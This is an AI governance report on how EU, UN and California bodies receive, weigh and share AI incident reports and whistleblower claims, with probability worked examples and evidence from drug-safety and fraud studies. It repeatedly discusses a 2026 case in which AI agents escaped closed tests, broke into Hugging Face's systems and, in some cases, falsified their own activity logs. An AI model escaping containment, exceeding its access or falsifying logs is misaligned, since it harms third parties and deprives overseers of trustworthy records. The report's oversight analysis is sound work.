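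Within seven working days, a reader confirms receipt and asks whether the sender personally saw what the message describes, roughly when, what kind of record would show it, and how many people can open that record. The reader does not ask for a name or a team. They also don't ask for more documents, because fetching them could leave traces in the company's access logs and expose the sender to a trade secrets claim. If the sender never replies, the office can keep the message in case a second one describes something similar.

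This sender replies that in the first week of March they saw an alert that an agent in a closed test had reached an outside website. A manager closed the ticket the next day, and the test continued. About 30 people can open the ticket, but only five heard the manager explain the decision on a call. The reader leaves the call out of the file for investigators because mentioning it would narrow the possible senders from about 30 people to five.

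The AI Office has to say by the fourteenth working day whether the matter is within its competence. It probably is, although the company might invoke the Act's exemption for testing.

The reader then writes the claim: "Between 1 and 7 March, an agent in a closed test reached an outside website. Monitoring raised an alert. Staff closed the ticket within a day, and the test continued." The reader leaves out the accusation about hiding, because nothing the sender saw shows what the managers intended. The rest can be checked against the network log, the alert, the ticket's history and the times at which the test ran.

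Before anyone contacts the developer, the reader shows the sender this wording and asks whether it could identify them. The AI Office can then request every alert about outside connections from January to April, because asking for the one ticket would reveal that somebody with access to it had talked. The larger set of alerts takes longer to read, but it may also uncover escapes the sender never saw.

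## Weighing a report, an allegation and a silence

Even an office with good reporting channels will hear nothing from most developers in most months, and what it does receive will often be one person's unconfirmed claim. Simple probability can show how much to infer from a silence or from such a claim. The AI figures in the examples below are hypothetical, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

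### What a silence is worth

Suppose a reportable event has a 30 per cent chance of occurring each quarter, and developers report 90 per cent of such events. In 1,000 quarters, about 300 would contain an event. Developers would report the event in 270 of those and stay silent in 30. The other 700 would be silent because nothing had happened. If an office hears nothing in a quarter, the chance that it missed an event is therefore 30 in 730, or about 4 per cent.

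If developers report only 30 per cent of events, they stay silent in 210 of the 300 quarters with an event. The chance that a silent quarter contains an event is then 210 in 910, or 23 per cent, not far below the office's initial estimate of 30 per cent.

If employees reveal 40 per cent of events, whether or not the developer reports them, they would reveal 84 of the 210 events that developers did not report. That leaves 126 events in 826 silent quarters, or 15 per cent. But if employees reveal only events that developers also report, they reveal none of the 210, and the figure stays at 23 per cent.

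The general formula is:

chance of an event after silence = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance of an event before the office takes the silence into account, and r is the chance that at least one channel would have revealed an event that occurred. If two independent channels catch shares a and b of events, r = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The formula assumes at most one event per quarter and no false reports.

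| Hypothetical case | r | Chance of an event after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report 90% of events | 90% | 4% |
| Developers report 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Developers report 30%, and employees independently reveal 40% | 58% | 15% |
| Developers report 30%, and employees reveal only some of the same events | 30% | 23% |

An honest company may still report only about 30 per cent of events. If a developer notices 70 per cent of events, recognises 60 per cent of those as reportable and files reports on 70 per cent of those it recognises, it reports about 29 per cent overall. Delays also make silence less informative. If a company eventually reports 90 per cent of events but has filed only a third of them by the time a panel looks, its silence is only slightly stronger evidence that nothing happened than silence from a company that never reports the rest.

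The result also depends on the legal definition. Cal OES considered the Hugging Face breach below California's threshold, so r is close to zero for similar events, and silence barely changes the probability that one occurred.

The same reasoning applies to omissions from a report that does arrive. A developer seldom gains by inventing an incident, so a report is good evidence that something happened, but what it omits is harder to interpret. California's four items don't include earlier warnings, and a developer that had received some would probably leave them out, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a report that mentions none. The EU's final report has to cover the root cause and related near misses. If the developer looked for earlier warnings and that report mentions none, this is better evidence that there were none.

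### What an allegation is worth

Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer's agents are regularly escaping from tests. Then someone sends an anonymous message claiming that they are. To weigh it, the panel member has to compare how likely such a message would be if the danger were real and if it were not. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent if the danger is real and 2 per cent if it is not, which makes the message ten times more likely when the danger is real. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 50, producing 10 messages, and the other 950 would produce 19. The chance that this message describes a real danger is therefore 10 in 29, or about 34 per cent.

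Calculating with odds is quicker. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying by ten gives 10 to 19. Statisticians call the multiplier the likelihood ratio.

At 34 per cent, the allegation is still more likely to be wrong than right. But a one-in-three chance of a serious danger easily justifies asking for records, though not making a public accusation.

The ratio of ten is the weakest number in this example, because it depends on how easily someone could have written the message without inside knowledge. Since the summer of 2026, anyone who reads the news has been able to write a plausible message about escaping agents. A vague message might be only twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, which would raise the probability of danger from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

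If a second employee saw the same danger independently and sent an equally strong message, the odds would become 100 to 19, or 84 per cent. But if the second sender had only read the first message and passed it on, the chance would stay at 34 per cent. They would have forwarded the message whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio is one. Ten more copies would also leave the chance unchanged, though they might feel persuasive.

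Many cases fall in between. Two employees who heard a manager describe an escape on the same call are good witnesses to what the manager said, but if the manager was mistaken about the escape, both their accounts of it will be wrong. It helps to ask every sender how they learned what they know, then count original observations instead of messages.

### Estimating the events that nobody revealed

When two channels cover the same period, an office can use their overlap to estimate how many events both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals appear in the next.

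Suppose developers report 12 events in a year and employees reveal 8, with 4 events on both lists. The office then knows of 16 separate events. Developers reported 4 of the 8 events that employees revealed, which suggests that they report about half of all events. If their 12 reports are half the total, there were about 24 events, including about 8 on neither list. The formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap (12 × 8 / 4 = 24).

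This works only if appearing in one list doesn't make an event more likely to appear in the other. A dramatic break-in with an outside victim would probably prompt both a company report and disclosures from several employees. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With 6 shared events instead of 4, the estimate would fall to 16, although the office would already know of 14.

Some events may also be invisible to both channels. If there were really 40 events, and only two or three loyal engineers knew about 16 of them, the other 24 could still produce lists of 12 and 8 with 4 in common. The office would then estimate 24 events, with no sign that the estimate was wrong.

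The estimate can also be too high. An employee has little reason to write about something the company has already reported, which would reduce the overlap. Officials may fail to recognise that a developer's "short and plain statement" and an anonymous message describe the same event. With such small numbers, one missed match changes the estimate a good deal. An overlap of 3 gives an estimate of 32, and an overlap of 5 gives about 19.

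The tally of the 2026 incidents credits each event only to whoever revealed it first, so nobody can apply the method to it. An office that wants to use the method later has to keep each channel's full list, including duplicates.

### Measured reporting rates in medicine

No AI office can yet measure what share of incidents is reported to it. Medical researchers have measured this in their own field by searching for harm independently and then checking how much of it had reached the official system.

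Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries, comparing the harmful drug reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection with those that reached spontaneous reporting systems, which rely on people to come forward. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the results lay between 82 and 98 per cent. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where the median under-reporting rate across five studies was 80 per cent, but in five hospital studies it was 95 per cent. Another 19 studies each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85 per cent.

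Reporting rates also vary widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4 per cent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 severe skin reactions.

If AI developers reported only 6 per cent of events, hearing nothing would lower a 30 per cent chance that an event had happened to 29 per cent. For a large break-in, the reporting rate is probably higher than that. Doctors often can't tell a drug reaction from the illness they are treating, whereas developers have logs and, in some places, a legal duty to report. Wei and Heim cite a 91 per cent reporting rate for wildlife strikes on aircraft, which shows that high rates are possible, at least when an event is hard to miss and several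 groups can report it. But developers have to report on themselves, while doctors who report a drug reaction are usually reporting on someone else's product.

American hospitals are a closer comparison because they must report some of the harm that happens in their own buildings. Inspectors from the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspectors attribute many of the gaps in hospitals' own records to narrow definitions of harm. Staff regarded 46 per cent of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm.

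A companion report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examines the 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported 5. Fifteen is a small sample, but if hospitals notice about half of reportable events and report a third of those, roughly one in six reaches an authority. At that rate, silence would reduce the 30 per cent chance to about 26 per cent.

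The hospitals' habit of treating harm as an expected side effect seems likely to carry over to AI. A team that sees its agents break small rules every week may stop counting these breaches as incidents. Ignorance of the reporting rules could matter as much as concealment. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

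Medical device makers have a reporting duty closer to that of AI developers, because they must report on their own products by a deadline. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturers' reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 71 per cent arrived within the required 30 days and 9.1 per cent took more than six months. The headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports seems to include about 685,000 with missing or invalid dates, so the number known to be late is nearer 600,000.

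The study can't show how many events manufacturers never reported. But it suggests that an office should estimate a separate rate for each company, since three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. There are far fewer frontier developers than device makers, so one slow company could distort the overall results even more. Reports on high-risk devices were also late more often than reports on low-risk ones (22.4 against 6.9 per cent), so an office shouldn't assume that companies will report fastest on their most dangerous products.

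In December 2019, Canada began requiring hospitals to report serious drug reactions. According to the Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program*, hospitals' share of all reports rose from 1.3 per cent to 9 per cent in 2020, then fell to 6.5 per cent in 2022. The law probably increased hospital reporting, but these figures don't show what share of reactions was reported, and the pandemic began just after the change.

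Reporting also remained very uneven. From 2020 to 2022, a group of four Toronto hospitals filed 38 reports, while a group of five in Quebec filed 1,713. The Quebec group's patients are very unlikely to have suffered 45 times as many serious reactions. Similarly, the AI developer with the most incident reports may simply be the one that looks hardest for incidents, so a panel that ranked companies by their report counts would reward them for looking less.

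A rising total can also mislead. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that, after the law changed, growth in the European drug reaction database seems to have come mainly from reports of non-serious reactions by people outside the health professions. If California widened its definition of an incident, reports would probably increase even if the models behaved no worse.

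### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Fraud resembles the cases a panel worries about most, because people inside the company may be hiding something. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed each fraud.

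Someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud in 152 cases. Employees accounted for 17 per cent of these cases, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) for 14.5, and journalists and industry regulators for 13 each. Auditors accounted for about 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial markets, for 7. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 per cent.

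The 17 per cent figure is the share of known frauds that employees revealed. It should not be read as the chance that an employee will reveal a fraud, because that also depends on how many frauds stay hidden.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated what share of corporate frauds come to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Its former clients, about a fifth of large public companies, suddenly faced new auditors and closer scrutiny from journalists and short sellers. The researchers compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light at these companies and at others. They concluded that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times (95 per cent confidence interval: 24 to 45 per cent). The true share may be lower, since even intense scrutiny probably missed some.

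Multiplying a third by 17 per cent suggests that employees are the first to expose about one fraud in 20. The estimate is imprecise because the two studies define fraud differently and some employees may have secretly tipped off the journalists or short sellers who got the credit. Still, if the hypothetical example used 5 per cent instead of 40, employees' silence would lower the chance of an event only from 23 to 22 per cent.

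ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure. In this survey, members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described 2,402 cases they had investigated. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the cases, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about a quarter of the cases. But the examiners supplied the cases themselves, and all of them were detected frauds. They were also crimes against the employer, such as theft or false invoices, so employees who reported them were helping the company. An employee who reports an AI developer to a regulator is usually acting against the company's wishes. The fraud studies by Dyck and colleagues are therefore the better guide for AI.

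The evidence from corporate fraud doesn't fully apply to AI. A large fraud often ends in losses that investors can see, but a dangerous ability in an unreleased model might not affect a company's accounts at all. AI also has few outside auditors and no close equivalent of the short seller. But AI employees may be more willing to come forward than the average accountant, since many have already spoken publicly about danger. The Arthur Andersen method assumes that the companies under scrutiny had been no worse than the rest beforehand. Nobody knows whether that is true of OpenAI, so the intense scrutiny of its agents after July 2026 may not be a sound basis for estimating how much goes unseen at other AI companies.

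The first study also contains evidence on what makes employees speak up. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues add that these rewards do not seem to have caused too many frivolous suits. They found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron, had any effect. That is a discouraging result for laws that protect employees of AI companies without offering a reward, although the data ended only two years after the Act passed.

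### Checking an allegation

Each check on an allegation is meant to show whether the message would be much more likely if the danger were real than if it were not. For example, the previous section described a claim that in early March an agent in a closed test reached an outside website, an alert went off, staff closed the ticket within a day, and the test continued.

The investigator should first separate what the sender saw from what they heard and what they concluded. This sender saw the alert and the ticket, heard a manager explain the decision, and concluded that managers were hiding something. Hearsay may point to a witness or a record, but it should count for less until the investigator finds one.

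The investigator then asks which documents would exist if the claim were true and who else might hold a copy. A screenshot from the sender is weak evidence because it is easy to fake. The evidence is much stronger if the sender describes an alert before the office finds it in records obtained from the developer. A missing record doesn't prove that the sender lied. In the Hugging Face case, some agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so the investigator may need to compare the developer's logs with the website's.

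A sender who lost a promotion, joined a competitor or hoped for a reward may still be right, so such a motive is a reason to check the report more carefully rather than drop it. Beri and Baker note that the whistleblowers they studied often had several motives, not only moral ones. The developer has a motive too, so its reply deserves the same scrutiny.

Before contacting the developer, the investigator should write down the innocent explanations and the record that would confirm each one:

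- The "outside" website was a copy inside the test environment, which the network log would show.
- The site was on a list of approved connections, and the list has a dated version from before the test.
- The alert was a false alarm, and the engineer who closed the ticket recorded why.
- Staff blocked the connection before letting the test continue, so the settings changed that day.

An honest employee could easily miss any of these explanations, particularly one who could see the ticket but not the network settings. The company's explanation is harder to judge if the investigator thinks of the alternatives only after hearing it.

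The most useful check is to ask for a detail that the source could give correctly only if the account were true. For example, the investigator can ask which page the agent opened and at what time, if the alert recorded this, and then ask the website's owner for its visitor log without mentioning the allegation. If the agent never left the test environment, the log should contain no matching visit. Asking for the ticket number is not enough, because anyone with access to the ticket would know it, including someone who had misunderstood the event or wanted to cause trouble.

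Suppose a truthful sender would give a matching answer 80 per cent of the time, and a mistaken or dishonest sender would do so 10 per cent of the time. A match would raise the chance that the allegation is true from 34 to 81 per cent. A wrong answer would still leave it at about 10 per cent, because truthful people misremember times and websites delete logs.

An investigation can support the claim, contradict it or leave it unresolved. The office should keep an unresolved claim on file rather than treat it as false, since a later message may supply what was missing. If the sender was honestly mistaken, the office should explain the mistake where it can do so without revealing other people's information, and no one should penalize the sender. People who fear punishment for an error will wait until they are certain, which may be too late when the danger is of a new kind.

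People accused in a message also need protection. The office should share their names only with those who need them, give the accused a chance to respond before it reaches a finding, and correct the record with everyone who saw the allegation if it turns out to be wrong. It should also assess what happened separately from what anyone intended. Even after reading hundreds of articles on each case, Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had committed deliberate fraud, been grossly negligent or made mistakes.

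To call a report malicious, the office needs evidence that the sender knew it was false, such as an altered log or a message to a friend admitting they made it up. A grudge and a wrong conclusion are not enough. Even an altered log doesn't establish whether the agent got out, because someone with a true story may forge a document to make it more convincing. The investigator should discard the forgery and still check the website's own records.

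## Getting the evidence to a panel and acting on it

An office that has checked an incident report or an employee's message has no general duty to show the result to an AI risk panel. The EU panel can ask for documents from developers and send the AI Office a formal warning, but it has no stated right to read what developers and whistleblowers have already sent to that office. The UN panel has to work with what others publish or volunteer.

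### Asking a developer for documents

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the EU panel can obtain documents. A rapporteur (the member in charge of a particular task) must make the request, and at least a third of the members must authorise it, which is 20 people when all 60 seats are filled. The rapporteur must show that they can't do the task without the documents and are asking for no more than the task requires. Once the AI Office considers the request complete, it has two weeks to decide. It must take trade secrets into account and give reasons if it refuses.

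If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the developer a request under Article 91 of the AI Act. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the answers, through a secure system and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first explain how they will protect the material, and the Office can still withhold the answers if it foresees a security risk. The regulation has no rule on how much these three people may tell the other 57 panel members.

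The Commission also has a good deal of influence over who can ask. It appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the panel's chair, and the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat. Members may start tasks on their own initiative, but the regulation doesn't specify how those tasks get a rapporteur. A cooperative AI Office could easily solve this, but the gap would matter more if the panel wanted documents that the Office preferred not to request.

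### Reports the AI Office already holds

This procedure covers documents that the Commission obtains from a developer at the panel's request, not incident reports already in the Office's files. Nothing else in the Act or the regulation entitles the panel to see those reports.

A rapporteur could try to get around this by asking the Commission to request copies of every incident report a developer has filed. The developer has those copies, and the request would be easy to define. The same approach would not work for a whistleblower's message, because the developer has no copy and asking for one would reveal that the message exists.

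The Office may still choose to share its files. Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, source code, details of investigations and matters of national security. The article probably allows the Office to show an incident report to a panel member helping with the case, since members do official work under the Act. Members have signed confidentiality declarations, and the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy binds them even after they leave. Sharing a whistleblower's file would be harder to justify, because the Office's rule on getting a sender's consent before identifying them to third parties may also apply to panel members. The Office could avoid the problem by giving members a reworded version of the claim, approved by the sender.

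Article 78 doesn't prevent authorities from issuing warnings, and it lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Cal OES might qualify if such an agreement existed, but the UN panel wouldn't, because it is not a regulator. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on both the EU and UN panels, could therefore read a developer's answers for the EU panel and have to leave them out of a UN brief on the same incident.

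Hjalmar Wijk, one of the METR investigators, is probably in a similar position. He appears on the European Commission's list of panel members, and he has read far more about the Hugging Face breach than the public has. But he presumably can't tell the other panel members anything that OpenAI had the right to redact from the investigators' report.

Members can also gather evidence themselves. If at least three request a hearing, the chair may have the secretariat organise one, for example with a company whose systems an AI agent broke into. The Commission must publish a list of participants and the hearing's conclusions, so a hearing would not suit an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

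### Sending a qualified alert

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give a contact at the developer, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. Members can include information they gathered on their own initiative, so they could use public traces, a victim's logs or a message from an employee.

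An alert needs a majority of all 60 members, or 31 votes. At most three members will have read any documents that the Commission obtained at the panel's request. The others will have to trust those three or vote on public evidence. This could make it hard to agree on an alert about an unreleased model, for which most of the evidence is confidential.

The grounds for an alert also concern a model, not a company's conduct. If the panel had drafted an alert in September 2026 using OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation, it would have had plenty of facts about what the agents did. But it could have used the company's weak escalation only as background to the risk from a particular model. OpenAI might also have argued that the Act did not cover one of the two models because it was unreleased.

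An alert can lead to action under the next three articles, while Article 94 protects the developer:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission can require documents and information from the developer |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so, including panel members. The Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code |
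| 93 | The Commission can ask the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 94 | The developer has procedural rights, normally including at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure |

The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to use these powers. If it decides not to, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to give the panel reasons. If it acts, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures.

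The Commission can also use these powers without an alert, but an alert obliges the Office to make a decision. That obligation matters most when the Office has overlooked a danger or is reluctant to act on it. When the Office is already investigating, as it was in October, members may achieve more by helping with the questions.

The process is too slow for some emergencies. In July, OpenAI's agents took about three days to get from a new message board into Hugging Face's systems, but the Office's two-week period begins only after 31 members have agreed. The panel's rules of procedure can include a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. This would save time if the rules allowed it for alerts.

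The panel does not appear to have sent an alert. The European Commission mentioned none in its account of the panel's work on 25 November, and two days earlier members were still discussing the scope of their first work on loss of control, hacking, manipulation and other risks. An alert may have gone unpublished, however, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not expressly require it to publish alerts.

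### What California will pass on

California offers outside experts even less. It restricts developers' summaries of internal risk to people with a need to know, so a panel member would probably have to work for Cal OES to have any chance of reading one.

SB 53 requires only one regular publication from Cal OES, a yearly report on critical safety incidents, which the State of California lists as due from 1 January 2027. The report must contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The attorney general must produce a similar report on disclosures by covered employees that also protects the employees' identities.

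These exclusions could remove much of what a panel would want to know about an incident like the Hugging Face breach. An explanation of how agents escaped a test environment might expose weaknesses in the developer's cybersecurity, and naming the model would identify the developer. The panel could still learn how many incidents Cal OES had reviewed, and perhaps what kinds, but a low count would be hard to interpret because the reporting threshold is high.

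### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, the EU panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Constantin reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told members that the first requests for information had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

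OpenAI and Anthropic received the formal requests after the Office judged the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews. Those documents are not public, so outsiders can't tell what was missing. The companies now have a stronger reason to answer fully, because the Commission can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. A company that leaves an awkward fact out of its own safety report usually faces no such direct penalty.

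The requests to which panel members contributed questions required the companies to list every breach of containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This was one of the subjects of the 9 October meeting, so the question may have come from the panel, but the Commission has not identified which questions did.

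The question about every breach of containment is especially useful because the answer doesn't depend on whether the developer thought an event was reportable. OpenAI had filed a report on Hugging Face but not on RubyGems. If its agents had escaped a closed environment to reach RubyGems, OpenAI would have to include that incident. But the company can list only the breaches it has found, and it expected the review of its logs to take months. It could also argue that incidents during testing fall outside the Act.

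The panel seems to have contributed its questions informally, since the Commission's account mentions neither a rapporteur's request nor the support of a third of the members. This was probably quicker, and it gave members a say in what the Office asked. But the regulation provides access to the answers only after a formal request by a rapporteur, so members who only suggested questions have no stated right to read them. The Office updated members on its enforcement actions at their first in-person meeting, on 23 November. The Commission did not say whether they saw any of the companies' answers.

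### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September, 26 days after OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation appeared. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, so the panel had a good chance of being heard. The panel names OpenAI's own disclosures and METR's investigation among its sources. Both depended on OpenAI, which had let METR's staff in. Hugging Face's disclosures and the wider research came from elsewhere, but they could not show what had happened inside OpenAI.

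Even the investigators' published report gave the UN panel less evidence than they had collected. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after feedback from OpenAI. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but panel members could not check the conclusions because they had no access to the underlying transcripts.

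The brief covers agent activity between May and July, broadly the same period as OpenAI's account. Two days after the brief came out, Transluce published records in which the earliest clear activity was in March. The panel could not have used those records in September, but it has described the brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post updates, so it can still use them in an update.

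Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a company's failures as a technical problem with its models. They quote "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is the software store that the agents misused) as an example of language that shifts blame away from the people who built and ran the system. They warn against treating agents' written reasoning as evidence of humanlike motives. They would rather rely on corporate liability than on predictions of catastrophe, which scientists dispute. They also criticize the choice of case and the panel's own lack of openness.

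This is somewhat unfair to the panel. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describe neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief attributes the agents' goal-directed behaviour to corporate choices about training, testing and access. But the available evidence may well have influenced the panel's emphasis. The investigators had analysed the agents' work in detail, while the main account of what OpenAI's managers had done came from OpenAI, and a panel that can't question managers will find it easier to write about the models.

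The brief reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider. It makes no recommendations, because the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel does conclude that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a strong reason to collect reports internationally, but the UN panel has no power to do so.

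### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that he had sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face breach.

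A subpoena can demand much more than SB 53's four-item report, including internal messages and records of who knew about the agents' activity. What OpenAI has handed over is not public. The lawsuit may make some of it public, because both sides can demand documents, question witnesses and file evidence in court. But a judge can seal trade secrets, and an early settlement could keep most of the evidence private. Bonta's lawyers will look mainly for proof of legal fault, so they may have little interest in technical evidence that a panel would find useful.

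The table compares the information about OpenAI's agents that is publicly known to have come through each route. It includes the METR and Redwood investigation because the UN panel relied on it.

| Route | Power to compel OpenAI | What it obtained | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief | None | Published disclosures and research | Everyone |
| METR and Redwood investigation | None | About 1,300 transcripts, message board data and interviews with nine researchers | The investigators; the public can read their redacted report |
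| Voluntary documents to the AI Office | None | Material that the Office judged insufficient | The AI Office |
| AI Office's formal requests | Yes | Questions are partly public, answers are not | The AI Office and anyone it may lawfully show |
| Incident report to Cal OES | Yes, above the legal threshold | No report on the Hugging Face breach | Nobody, since there was no report |
| California attorney general's subpoena | Yes | Not public | The attorney general's office, and the public if evidence comes out in court |

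The voluntary investigation produced the most detailed public evidence. The results of the formal requests and the subpoena may be confidential, so the public record doesn't show that voluntary access works better. OpenAI invited the investigators after Hugging Face had exposed the breach, when refusing outside scrutiny would have looked bad. A panel can't count on a similar invitation after an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed.

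### Proposals for a right of access

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has signed an open letter to EU leaders with other groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. As Uuk summarises it, the signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify developers' declarations, for example about computing power and test results. These changes would mainly strengthen the AI Office, and the panel would learn more only if the Office shared its findings.

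In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need when deciding whether to halt an AI system. Perez used two language models to code a set of AI incidents and retained 1,213 of them. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody had stopped the system. Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop systems in only seven.

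In incidents involving AI agents, authorities mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the agents, not the legal power to do so. Better access to evidence would therefore not be enough on its own, but it could help authorities recognise that they need a way to stop a system before the next incident.

A panel is not a supervising authority, and its members act as evaluators only when the Commission appoints them. For panels to see incident reports, lawmakers would probably have to mention them expressly. Giving all 60 EU panel members complete files would raise serious objections. Developers might write less candidly if they expected dozens of outsiders to read their reports, and some of those outsiders might later work for a competitor. The regulation allows the Commission to dismiss a member who breaks confidentiality, but by then a competitor may have the information.

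The security objection is stronger. An incident report may describe a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, or a way to evade the developer's monitoring. A thief could exploit either, and a report is harder to protect when it goes to 60 readers across many institutions than when it stays with a small team. A panel member who knows the company might also recognise a whistleblower from a few details.

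A more limited right would meet most of these objections. Every panel member could see a register listing the date of each incident report, the developer, the type of event and whether the case was still open. A rapporteur and two contributors could read the full reports through the existing secure system, while the AI Office kept whistleblowers' files and passed on approved summaries. The register would still be sensitive, but the Office has already given the Advisory Forum, which includes industry representatives, an overview of technological developments that covered incidents. It would be hard to justify giving less to panel members who have signed confidentiality declarations.

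A register would also make the existing power to request documents more useful. A rapporteur must justify the amount, scope and type of information they want, which is very difficult if they don't know that an incident has happened.
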